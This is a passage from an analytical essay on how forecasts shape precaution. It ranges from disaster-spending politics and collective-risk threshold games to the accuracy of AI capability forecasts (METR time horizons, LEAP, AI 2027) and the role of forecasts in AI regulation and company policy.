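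Donor officials answer to politicians, who may have little reason to prefer prevention either. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared disaster spending in the United States with election results. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparedness, although the study estimated that each dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage. *Disaster Relief Helps the Incumbent* (Malhotra, 2012) reports that, in data from 1988 to 2004, doubling relief payments before an election raised the incumbent's vote share by about half a percentage point.

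In two large national surveys, a large majority of voters supported more spending on disaster prevention, even if it meant higher taxes or less money for relief (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024, *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*). Many respondents mentioned prevention before the interviewers raised it. Ballot measures to fund disaster prevention also passed as often as other ballot measures, so the support was not limited to survey answers.

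Gilens and colleagues also reinterpret a survey by Michael Bechtel and Massimo Mannino, in which the median respondent gave preparedness 48% of an imaginary disaster budget. The federal government, by contrast, spends at least twice as much on relief as on prevention. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) reports Bechtel and Mannino's own conclusion that people oppose preparedness spending because they lack information about its benefits, not because they lack experience with disasters.

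Both sets of findings can be true, since voters may want a levee but never learn which politician paid for it, whereas a relief check arrives while the disaster is in the news. Gilens and colleagues cite evidence that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than prevention. If so, telling politicians what voters want and telling voters what politicians have done might produce more prevention than better forecasts would.

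### Slower and less familiar harms

Most people who responded well to weather forecasts were protecting themselves. Someone who stays indoors on a hot day needs nobody's permission and benefits directly. Companies that fixed the year 2000 bug also protected themselves, but a coal plant's owner gains little by closing it.

Forecasts that exaggerated the heat did little harm because people who took precautions lost only an afternoon outdoors. If a government closed an industry because of an exaggerated forecast, the losses could be large and permanent. The finding that underestimates are the dangerous errors therefore can't be applied to a new technology without estimating the losses the precaution would cause.

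The findings about lead time apply more widely, but how much warning is needed depends on the precaution. Snowplow crews need hours of warning and farmers need weeks. Replacing a country's power stations takes decades, so an early, rough projection may be more useful than a precise one that arrives after new coal plants have opened.

Weather forecasters get repeated feedback, and this is the hardest of their advantages to reproduce when forecasting technological harm. The US National Hurricane Center calculates the odds for each storm from its forecast errors over the previous five years, and the monsoon forecasters could test their method on 50 years of past weather. Shrader and colleagues also found signs that forecasts had less effect on deaths in counties where they were usually less accurate, perhaps because people had learned to trust them less. Forecasters have no record of errors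 for a harm that has never happened, so they can't show that events they call 30% likely happen about 30% of the time, and a relief fund would not know what forecast probability should trigger its payments.

Some drought schemes release money when satellites detect dry soil or dying vegetation, without using long-range forecasts. Some AI companies have made commitments that also depend on measurements. Measurements work as triggers for drought because plants wither months before people starve. A similar trigger would have failed for the Antarctic ozone hole, which appeared without such an early sign. A trigger based on chlorine would have worked only if somebody had known in advance what level was dangerous.

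## Experiments on groups, officials and the public

If scientists had known the dangerous level of chlorine in advance, countries might also have agreed more easily to share the cost of staying below it. Experimenters can't rerun the ozone talks, but they can give groups of people a similar problem and vary how much each group knows about it.

### Groups that must avoid a loss together

Many of these experiments adapt a game that the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008). Students played in groups of six, and each received €40. In each of ten rounds, every student put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the students kept whatever they had not given, and the researchers spent the fund on a newspaper advertisement about the climate. If it fell short,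 the students risked losing everything they had left. Each group knew whether its risk was 90%, 50% or 10%.

A student who paid a fair share of the target, €20, had €20 left. In a group that gave nothing, a student would keep on average €4 at a 90% risk of loss, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. Paying was therefore worthwhile only if the risk was above 50%, the break-even probability from the cost-loss rule. At 90%, only about half the groups avoided the loss, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later study that reran that version of the game. One group in ten reached the target at 50%, and none did at 10%.

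The students responded to the forecast, and those facing a 10% risk were right to keep their money. The failure of half the groups at a 90% risk is harder to explain, because every member would have gained from success. Inter Press Service reports that students who saw somebody hold back tended to stop giving too. They gave heavily again when failure looked likely, but too late, and some groups missed the target by a few euros.

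### Why a known threshold helps

Milinski's students knew exactly how much they had to raise. In *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes*, the economist Scott Barrett (2012) explains why knowing the exact amount matters. His argument is easiest to follow with numbers from an experiment he later ran with Astrid Dannenberg.

Ten players can each buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 and ten expensive chips at €1. Every chip bought pays €0.05 to each of the ten players. A cheap chip earns the group €0.50, but its buyer gets back only half of what she paid. Each player does best by buying nothing, but if they all do so, they end up poorer than if everyone had bought the cheap chips. This is a *prisoners' dilemma*, the simplest form of the free-rider problem.

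Now suppose that every player loses €15 unless the group buys at least 150 chips. If the other nine players have bought 15 chips each, the tenth can complete the total by buying ten cheap chips and five expensive ones, which cost her €6. If she buys fewer, she saves at most €6 and loses €15. She will buy the chips, and so will everyone else who expects the others to do their part. Barrett writes that "nature herself enforces an agreement" in this case, because the threatened loss gives players a reason to keep to it.

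The dilemma has become a *coordination problem*, in which people gain by doing what they expect the others to do. The group can still fail, because a player who expects nobody else to buy chips can't reach 150 alone and will buy none either. Barrett also finds that when avoiding the catastrophe brings only a modest net benefit, treaties usually fail to prevent it even if everyone knows where the threshold is.

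An uncertain threshold brings the dilemma back. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after her own return of €0.05. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 145 and 155 chips, one more chip within that range cuts the chance of disaster by a tenth. This is worth €1.50 to her, so she buys it. If the threshold could be anywhere between 140 and 160, the chip cuts the chance by only a twentieth, which is worth €0.75, so she keeps her money. The chip would have saved the ten players €7.50 between them. The widest range at which she will still buy is

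loss / (cost of a chip − own return) = 15 / 0.95 ≈ 15.8 chips

Uncertainty about the size of the loss has no such effect. If the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, paying €6 to complete the total would still save her at least €10, and €15 on average.

### How narrow the range has to be

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested both predictions. Groups that were unsure how large the loss would be cooperated about as well as groups that knew, but cooperation collapsed when groups were unsure where the threshold was.

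Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then varied the width of the range. In a German laboratory, 500 students played in groups of ten. Each student first proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding. Everyone then bought chips, and a computer drew the threshold afterward.

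| Where the threshold could be | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 chips | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

With a range of 145 to 155, the six groups that were not certain of escaping still had at least a 30% chance. With the widest range, one group had a 7% chance and the others had none.

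Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 removed four-fifths of the uncertainty but saved no groups, while narrowing it by another ten chips made four groups completely safe. Someone paying for research on the threshold would have seen no effect on cooperation for most of the project and might have cancelled it just before it became useful. But if the research could not have narrowed the range below about 16 chips, cancelling it would not have reduced cooperation.

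Making precaution cheaper can also have the same effect as making the forecast more precise. If the expensive chips cost €0.60 instead of €1, the widest range of possible thresholds that still allows cooperation would rise from about 16 chips to about 27, so a threshold somewhere between 140 and 160 should no longer prevent cooperation. The United States could sign the Montreal Protocol even though no known threshold gave other countries a reason to keep their promises, because on the EPA's figures it would have gained even from acting alone.

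Climate thresholds are much less certain than the ones the students faced when they failed. Barrett and Dannenberg cite an estimate that the polar ice sheets could become unstable somewhere between 350 and 550 ppm of carbon dioxide, and the air already holds more than 350 ppm. Scientists hope to detect early signs that a threshold is near, but Barrett and Dannenberg warn that such signs may never appear, or may appear too late for anyone to cut emissions in time.

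### A warning halfway through

In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested the effect of a late warning. Groups of six at an Australian university played ten rounds, starting with $40 each, and lost 90% of their remaining money if the group's contributions fell short of a threshold. Some groups knew from the start that the threshold was $120. The others knew only that it was between $0 and $240, and some of these groups unexpectedly received a narrower range after five rounds.

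| What the groups knew | Average total given | Groups that gave at least $120 |
|---|---|---|
| $120 from the start | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 30% |
| $84 to $156 after round 5 | $109 | 40% |
| $108 to $132 after round 5 | $124 | 70% |

The most precise warning clearly raised contributions in the last five rounds, while the less precise one had no clear effect. So a precise forecast can revive cooperation that has begun to fade. But there were only ten groups of each kind, so the difference between 30% and 70% could be due to chance. Even after the most precise warning, only two of the ten groups gave the $132 that would have made them safe. A fair share of that was $22 per player, only $2 more than a fair share of $120.

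The first two versions of the game copied an earlier experiment by Dannenberg and others, in which groups gave €121 when the threshold was known and €101 when it was uncertain. The Australian averages are almost identical, which is good evidence that the basic effect is real. Hurlstone and colleagues also cite research in which groups cooperated more when there was an uncertain threshold than when there was none. Forecasting that a threshold exists may therefore be useful well before anyone knows where it is.

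### How far the games apply

The players in Australia took home about $20 on average. They were spending money the experimenters had just given them and didn't have to justify their choices to anyone, whereas a minister spends voters' money and hears from companies that would lose out. They also had no reason to doubt the experimenters' account of the threshold, and nobody was paying for a rival estimate. Milinski told Inter Press Service that cooperation falls as groups grow and that real climate negotiations are much more complicated. These differences suggest that governments would do worse than students with the same information.

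But governments, unlike the players, can talk for years and punish one another through trade. Communication helps even in a short game, without a better forecast. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Alessandro Tavoni and others in which a computer made three players give the maximum for three rounds and three others give nothing. Once players could choose for themselves, those who had kept their money still gave much less. When players could announce what they planned to give, the richer ones offered to make up the difference, and far more groups succeeded. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that communication also helped culturally mixed groups, although it had no effect on determined free riders.

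### Officials

A player in one of these games can act on a forecast immediately, but an official has to get an organization to act. Some of the best evidence on officials comes from studies of how they respond when researchers test a program. The result can serve as a *conditional forecast*, a prediction of what will happen if officials adopt a given policy.

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with Brazilian local governments. In the first, 764 officials, mostly mayors, estimated how much a program for young children would achieve in their own towns. The researchers gave them lottery tickets for a trip to the United States, which they could spend to learn what a study had found elsewhere. On average, the officials were willing to give up tickets worth about $36, and more for larger studies. Those who saw a result generally moved their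 estimates toward it, especially if the study was large, but about a quarter did not change theirs.

The second experiment measured what mayors did. The researchers randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute talk about studies showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. About 38% of those invited came. When the researchers checked 15 to 24 months later, 32% of the towns whose mayors had not been invited were sending such letters. Attending the talk raised the chance that a town sent them by 10 percentage points, and being invited raised it by about 4 points on average.

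This is rare evidence that information alone can change what a government does. But the letters were cheap and the mayors had the power to send them. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation with no research behind it might have worked as well. They also compared mayors who had the information with mayors who didn't, so the result doesn't show what a more precise estimate would have added.

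In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) examined precision directly by interviewing 400 government officials, aid agency staff and researchers. Each person assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a program on school enrollment, saw new results, and then assigned them again. The officials began with higher expectations than the researchers and were more confident in them, although they said they knew less about the programs.

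Participants tended to change their minds more when results were better than they had expected than when results were worse. They also paid too little attention to how precise the results were, though this was statistically significant in only some tests. To see how these habits would affect beliefs over time, Vivalt and Coville simulated six new studies of one program. The typical participant came to expect a gain of 4.5 percentage points, compared with 4.1 for someone who started with the same beliefs and weighed the evidence correctly. The participant's range of uncertainty was also 31% too narrow.

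Precision mattered more when participants decided how to spend money. In one part of the survey, 308 of them divided a small fund among cash payments to families, school meals and further research, knowing that the researchers would carry out one person's choice. Participants who saw imprecise results for cash payments gave 8.4 percentage points less of the fund to those payments and 5.7 points more to research. Seeing an effect one percentage point larger raised the share for cash payments by 7.1 points, so precision mattered about as much as a one-point difference in the size of the effect.

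It is unclear how the preference for good news would affect forecasts of harm, because good news about a program is a reason to adopt it, while good news about a danger is a reason to do nothing. Hjort and colleagues found little sign of the preference among Brazilian officials, although their test could have missed a modest one. Officials also differ in what they count as strong evidence. Nakajima (2021) found that American education officials preferred studies from places like their own, while the Brazilians gave no extra weight to studies from developing countries. The American officials did not prefer experiments to observational studies.

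### What cities did with their own results

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed 30 US cities that had tested 73 changes to letters, emails and similar messages between 2015 and 2019. A typical aim was to get more people to pay their bills on time. City staff had helped design the tests with the Behavioural Insights Team, a group that applies psychology to public services. Although the messages were cheap and had been tested on the cities' own residents, the cities later adopted only 27% of the changes.

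| Type of trial | Changes adopted |
|---|---|
| Estimated effect was negative | 25% |
| Positive, but possibly due to chance | 25% |
| Positive and statistically clear | 30% |
| Smallest third of effects | 17% |
| Largest third of effects | 38% |
| City had sent no such message before | 12% |
| City already sent a similar message | 67% |

Whether a result was statistically clear made almost no difference to whether cities adopted the change. Cities adopted more of the changes with large effects, but with only 73 trials this could be chance, and researchers could also have missed a moderate influence of the evidence. The gap in adoption between new and existing messages was 55 percentage points, which is much too large to be chance. Academics and behavioral specialists had predicted a gap of 11 points.

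DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to organizational inertia. A city that already mails a notice about unpaid bills has someone assigned to send it and only needs to change the wording, while a city that started mailing one for the test has to set up a new routine, and most never did. The researchers did not randomly assign which messages were new, but the gap was just as large between departments of the same city. When asked what would help them adopt successful messages, city employees ranked priority from their leaders among the most useful things and stronger evidence among the least useful.

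According to DellaVigna and colleagues, the cities got about a third of the improvement they would have got by adopting everything that worked. When they reanalyzed the Brazilian data, information also seemed to have a larger effect in towns that were already sending a letter, though they caution that another explanation fits that result too.

Officials use numerical forecasts to set interest rates. *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) examines disagreement within the committee that sets US rates. Members often preferred different policies, though they rarely voted against the majority. They disagreed mostly because they held different beliefs about how the economy works, and less because their forecasts differed. If so, giving every member the same accurate inflation forecast would leave most of the disagreement in place, because they would still expect different results from raising rates.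 A better conditional forecast, of what would happen if rates rose, might help more. The study is observational, so it can't show what would happen if members received different forecasts.

### The public

Governments might also respond to better forecasts because voters do. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) tested a first step toward that, whether people become more willing to support action when they learn how widely scientists agree. The study recruited 10,527 people online. Their initial estimates of the share of climate scientists who agree that people are changing the climate were about 12 percentage points too low on average. One group then read that the share is 97%, and another read an unrelated message.

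Effects in this kind of research are usually given in standard deviations, a measure of how much people differ from one another.

| Outcome | Effect of the 97% message |
|---|---|
| Estimate of scientific agreement | 0.47 |
| Belief that people cause climate change | 0.10 |
| Belief that climate change is real | 0.06 |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 |

With an effect of 0.47, the average reader of the message would score higher than about 68% of the comparison group. An effect of 0.02 would reduce that to 51%, and no effect would make it 50%. So the message corrected a factual belief, slightly changed what people believed about the climate, and had no detectable effect on the policies they wanted.

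A third group read the same message plus a statement that 88% of scientists surveyed consider climate change a crisis. The added statement had no further effect on worry or support, possibly because participants had already guessed the percentage almost correctly.

The participants were volunteers, and more than two-thirds had a university degree, so the averages may not hold for whole countries. They also read the message only once. Some earlier studies, mostly American, did find an effect on support for policy, but Većkalov and colleagues cite an analysis of many experiments in which various climate messages also failed to increase it. The message in this study contained nothing about what any policy would cost or achieve, which someone deciding whether to support a carbon tax would want to know.

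The message did not backfire among people on the political right or people who distrust climate scientists. Both groups corrected their estimates more than others did, because their initial estimates were further off. Revised forecasts of warming may be more divisive. The Living Library's *How People Update Beliefs about Climate Change* summarizes a study in which people already convinced of man-made warming responded more to news that it would be worse than expected, while doubters showed the opposite pattern. If scientists publish some findings that raise the projections and others that lower them, the two groups' beliefs could diverge even if both read the same research.

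### Where the laboratory and the field disagree

In most of these studies, information changed beliefs more easily than actions. The Indian farmers who changed how much land they planted after a monsoon forecast are an exception, but they controlled their own fields and kept the harvest. For the mayors who adopted reminder letters, the decision was also unusually easy to carry out. In the chip game, too, many students kept buying cheap chips under uncertainty even when they would no longer buy expensive ones.

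The results conflict most on the effect of precision. Precision greatly changed how students played, but American cities treated clear and inconclusive results almost alike. This is partly because a student who decided to buy a chip could act alone, while a city department that accepted a result still needed someone to print and mail the letters.

Governments passed most of their climate laws while the range for climate sensitivity was no narrower than in 1979, which also seems to contradict the games. But that range partly describes how much damage a given amount of carbon dioxide would do, and uncertainty about the size of a loss made little difference to what the students did. Sensitivity also affects where thresholds lie, because the higher it is, the less carbon dioxide it takes to push the world past a dangerous temperature. Scientists have never located such a threshold precisely enough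 to test whether governments would respond as the students did.

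## Forecasts of AI progress and risk: their accuracy and who has acted on them

Many forecasts about artificial intelligence also concern a threshold that nobody can locate, the point at which AI systems could do AI research without people and so speed up their own improvement. Some numerical forecasts of AI progress have come due, and forecasters mostly underestimated how fast AI systems would improve. Governments would most like to check the forecasts of harm from AI, but few of those have come due.

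### Forecasts of what AI can do

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock co-founded, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were a mix of *superforecasters*, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting contests, and experts on particular dangers. They answered 172 questions about threats such as AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, with deadlines from a few years ahead to 2100. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 questions to come due. On four questions about AI performance, the systems did far better than most participants had expected.

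| What AI systems were tested on | Superforecasters' probability for the actual result | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics problems (MATH) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Questions about long texts (QuALITY) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad, gold-medal standard by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four results depended on how quickly language models improved, so the participants probably made one large mistake rather than four. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would put the chance of all four at about 1 in 32,000, and the experts' at 1 in 500. The participants were not pessimistic about technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50.

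Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend rule. These rules were hard to beat partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly.

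Participants' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. In 2022 the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. The accuracy scores so far give no reason to prefer either estimate.

People who follow AI closely have done better over short periods. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, compared forecasts for 2025 with the results. The forecasts were fairly good overall. The clear exception was a set of hacking exercises, on which the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Some respondents had not extended the existing trend, and others thought companies would avoid reporting high hacking scores because they would invite scrutiny.

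The wording of a question can matter as much as the forecaster's judgment. In 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of more than 300 experts, about 60 superforecasters and a sample of the public. One early question was about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems of which people had solved one in 25 years. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving one, or substantially helping to, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. On the forecasting website Metaculus (2024), 17 people answered a stricter question about an AI working independently, and their median date was December 2035.

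On September 8, 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published a solution to one of the seven problems, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that a mathematician disputes the credit for the method. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven.

But LEAP counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, accepts the solution. The institute waits at least two years after publication, so the earliest it could accept this one is September 2028. Although AI solved the problem years before most panelists expected, their 10% forecast for 2027 will be scored as slightly too high. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, had noticed the rule. He gives 2% for 2027 and 40% for 2030 in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster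 Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

The more confident panelists often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his team was close to solving one of the problems and would do so within a year or a year and a half. Doubters cited authorities who seemed more credible, including the president of the Clay institute, who thought AI was very far from contributing anything serious to them. Hassabis has a commercial interest in such forecasts, and the solution came from a competitor, but his timing was off by only about two months.

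### The length of tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the software tasks they can complete. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled people attempt most of the tasks first, so that METR can record how long they take. AI systems then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that relates a system's chance of success to the time t that a person needs. With time on a logarithmic scale, the curve is

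chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here h is the system's *time horizon*, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, and b sets how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. AI systems usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a system works for two hours.

In its January 2026 update, METR (2026) calculated that horizons had doubled every 196.5 days since 2019, and every 130.8 days since 2023. The first rate multiplies them by 3.6 a year and the second by nearly 7. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. From there, horizons would reach 16 hours in February 2027 on the slower trend and in August 2026 on the faster one. In May 2026, before either date, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Projecting from a single model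 is shaky, but this suggests that even the faster trend did not overestimate progress.

LEAP's forecasters expected less progress. In April and May 2026, they estimated the longest task at which any model would succeed 80% of the time by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Extending the slower trend gives 3.7 hours, and the faster one 5.8. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster forecast was 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

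The measurements have become less certain as models have mastered more of the tasks. When METR corrected a mistake in its calculations, its horizon estimates for recent models fell by up to 20%, while those for older models changed less. METR (2026) warned in March that the results increasingly depend on choices about how to calculate them.

A longer horizon also doesn't make real work faster by the same factor. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, which most jobs lack. In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers expected AI tools to shorten their tasks by 24%, but the tools made them 19% slower. METR later found a modest speedup, which it thinks is an underestimate. So in at least this case, people overestimated how much AI would help at work, even though forecasters had underestimated its performance on tests.

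### When AI might outperform people

Long-term forecasts have changed quickly. In the largest survey of AI researchers, the median year by which there was an even chance that unaided machines could outperform people at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), finds a similar shift in prediction markets and in models that extrapolate computing power.

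The same researchers expected full automation of every occupation in 2116, which is 69 years after they expected machines to be able to do every task better than people. It is hard to justify so long a gap with any consistent picture of the future. Sarma and colleagues report that how a survey frames a question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years, so a single date from such a survey deserves little weight.

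LEAP defines *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) as a system that outperforms a strong professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. In spring 2026 the median expert thought there was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and gave 2050 as the likely date if that happens. Strictly, this is a forecast of how the panelists will vote. In an earlier report, the institute presented such a forecast as the probability of the event itself, and corrected the wording after critics objected.

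The year 2030 will be a harder test of some of the tournament's forecasts. One is the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022 the superforecasters put this at 1% and the experts at 9%.

*AI 2027* erred in the other direction for some time, predicting faster progress than occurred. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, published the scenario in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over AI research during 2027, and progress accelerates sharply. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August 2026 the group put the figure at 70 to 90%. The scenario was about right on how far Chinese models would lag behind American ones, but wrong that China would merge its AI projects into one national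 effort by mid-2026. Some of its authors had expected slower progress than the scenario described. Lifland's median date for an AI that could outdo the best human programmers was 2030.

Then METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, conclude that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which would put this part of the scenario five months ahead of schedule. This estimate is rough, because METR would not have been surprised by an overall speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3. If AI's share of the acceleration is the same throughout that range, AI could be speeding up progress by a factor of anywhere from 1.2 to 2.4.

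The forecasts have changed a great deal. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, he gave an even chance that AI would also replace the company's researchers before 2029. In November, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead all expected that to happen in 2027. They deserve credit for revising in public, but an official who planned around any one of these dates would have had to start again within months.

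Their November forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much. If governments do, the date can pass without showing that the forecasters misjudged the technology.

### Forecasts of harm

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports LEAP forecasts of harm collected in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters also gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens at all, will happen by 2031. Multiplying the experts' two figures gives about a 15% chance of such an event by 2031.

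Experts also estimated the chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert's estimates depended heavily on how fast AI improves before 2030.

| Chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The comparison does not estimate what slowing AI down would achieve, because a world in which progress turned out to be slow might also differ in other ways, such as weaker competition between companies. Someone deciding whether to restrict AI would need a forecast of what would happen with and without the restriction.

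Events through 2030 also won't show which figure in the first column was better. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 1% chance in each five-year period and another gives it 0.08%. Five years without a catastrophe would favor the second forecaster by a factor of only 0.9992/0.99, or about 1.009. It would take about 75 such periods in a row, or 375 years, to double the odds that the second forecaster is right. A catastrophe would settle the question much faster, but too late for the answer to be useful.

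Forecasts of smaller, more frequent harms are easier to score. The FBI counted nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. The median LEAP expert expected $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow through 2030 and $31 billion if it is rapid. The FBI's figure for 2026 will be one of the first tests of the panel's judgment about harm, though it also depends on how many victims report their losses and how well banks respond. An accurate forecast would still be only weak evidence that the same experts are right about catastrophes.

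### No counterpart to the greenhouse effect

Physicists can calculate how much extra energy a given amount of carbon dioxide traps, so Hausfather and colleagues could test the physics in old climate projections separately from the emissions those projections assumed. The closest thing in AI to that calculation is a *scaling law*. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve as its developers use more computing power. By their figures, using ten times as much computing power cuts the error by about 11%.

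Companies have relied on these curves to plan larger models, but the curves only forecast how well a model will predict text. Forecasting harm also requires estimating how a lower error affects a skill such as hacking, what people will let a system with that skill do, and how much damage will remain once others have defended themselves. Nobody has a tested law for any of these steps. The relation between computing and ability also changes whenever engineers find a better way to train models, whereas carbon dioxide absorbs infrared light the same way it did in 1972.

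The instruments for measuring AI progress also change. AI tests often become too easy within about two years, whereas a thermometer from 1970 still works, and METR's measurements are now least reliable for the longest tasks. If AI also speeds up AI research, the rate of progress depends on AI's capabilities, which are what the forecaster is trying to predict. Climate models include feedbacks as well, but scientists can check them against half a century of measurements.

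The AI Futures Project's model still depends heavily on its makers' assumptions. It originally used METR's horizons to predict when AI could replace a company's programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that nobody knows what horizon that would take, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added two methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave him similar dates. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but he supplied the key estimates for each method, so the results are not independent.

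Sarma and colleagues find that the field lacks forecasts whose target dates have passed, tests that stay hard as AI systems improve, and independent checks of its most influential forecasting models. They hold up climate modeling as a standard. Climate scientists in the 1970s had to wait decades to see whether their forecasts were right, but some AI developers expect AGI within one to four years.

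### Forecasts in law and company policy

A document can *cite* a forecast without anyone relying on it. Officials *considered* a forecast if they were required to weigh it or if there is evidence that they did. The forecast was *decisive* only if they would have acted differently without it. Most documented uses of AI forecasts are of the first two kinds.

| Decision or document | Forecast or trend | Grade |
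|---|---|---|
| UK discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit | Epoch AI's trends | Cited |
| EU computing threshold | Epoch AI's work, in the Commission's explanation | Cited, possibly considered |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies' estimates of when they will reach new levels of risk | Considered, for those who sign |
| Anthropic's scaling policy | Likely improvement between tests | Considered |
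| Machine Intelligence Research Institute's change of strategy, 2023 | Its leaders' view that little time was left | Decisive |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risks. California adopted a threshold ten times higher in 2025. President Biden had used the same figure in a 2023 order, which President Trump later revoked. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing used to train leading models grows four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, leading models would go from the lower threshold to the higher one in about a year and a half, and any fixed threshold soon covers many more models than it did at first.

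These rules, like some drought schemes, take effect when a measurement reaches a set level, so no official has to believe a forecast at the time. The law does use prediction in a small way, because a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold. This is easy to foresee, since the developer has already booked the computers. The threshold itself is based on a more difficult forecast, that more computing means more danger, which has become less reliable as developers have learned to get more from smaller models.

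The Code of Practice, which the EU published in July 2025 to help developers comply with the act, goes further. Developers who sign it define levels of risk and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level they have already reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution and may draw on surveys and other companies' forecasts, but they must explain their assumptions. The code also lists forecasts of trends in computing, data and energy as a way to gather information about risks. It is unusual for rules to require forecasts from the people who could take a precaution. Outsiders mostly can't see the estimates, so it isn't known whether one has ever changed a company's plans.

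Company policies use forecasts mainly to cover the time between tests. Under the versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy in force in 2025, Anthropic informally estimated how much a model might improve before the next round of testing, and said it hoped to make these estimates good enough to rely on. The tests had more influence than these estimates. In May 2025, Anthropic tightened its safeguards for the model Claude Opus 4 because tests could no longer rule out that it would help someone make dangerous weapons.

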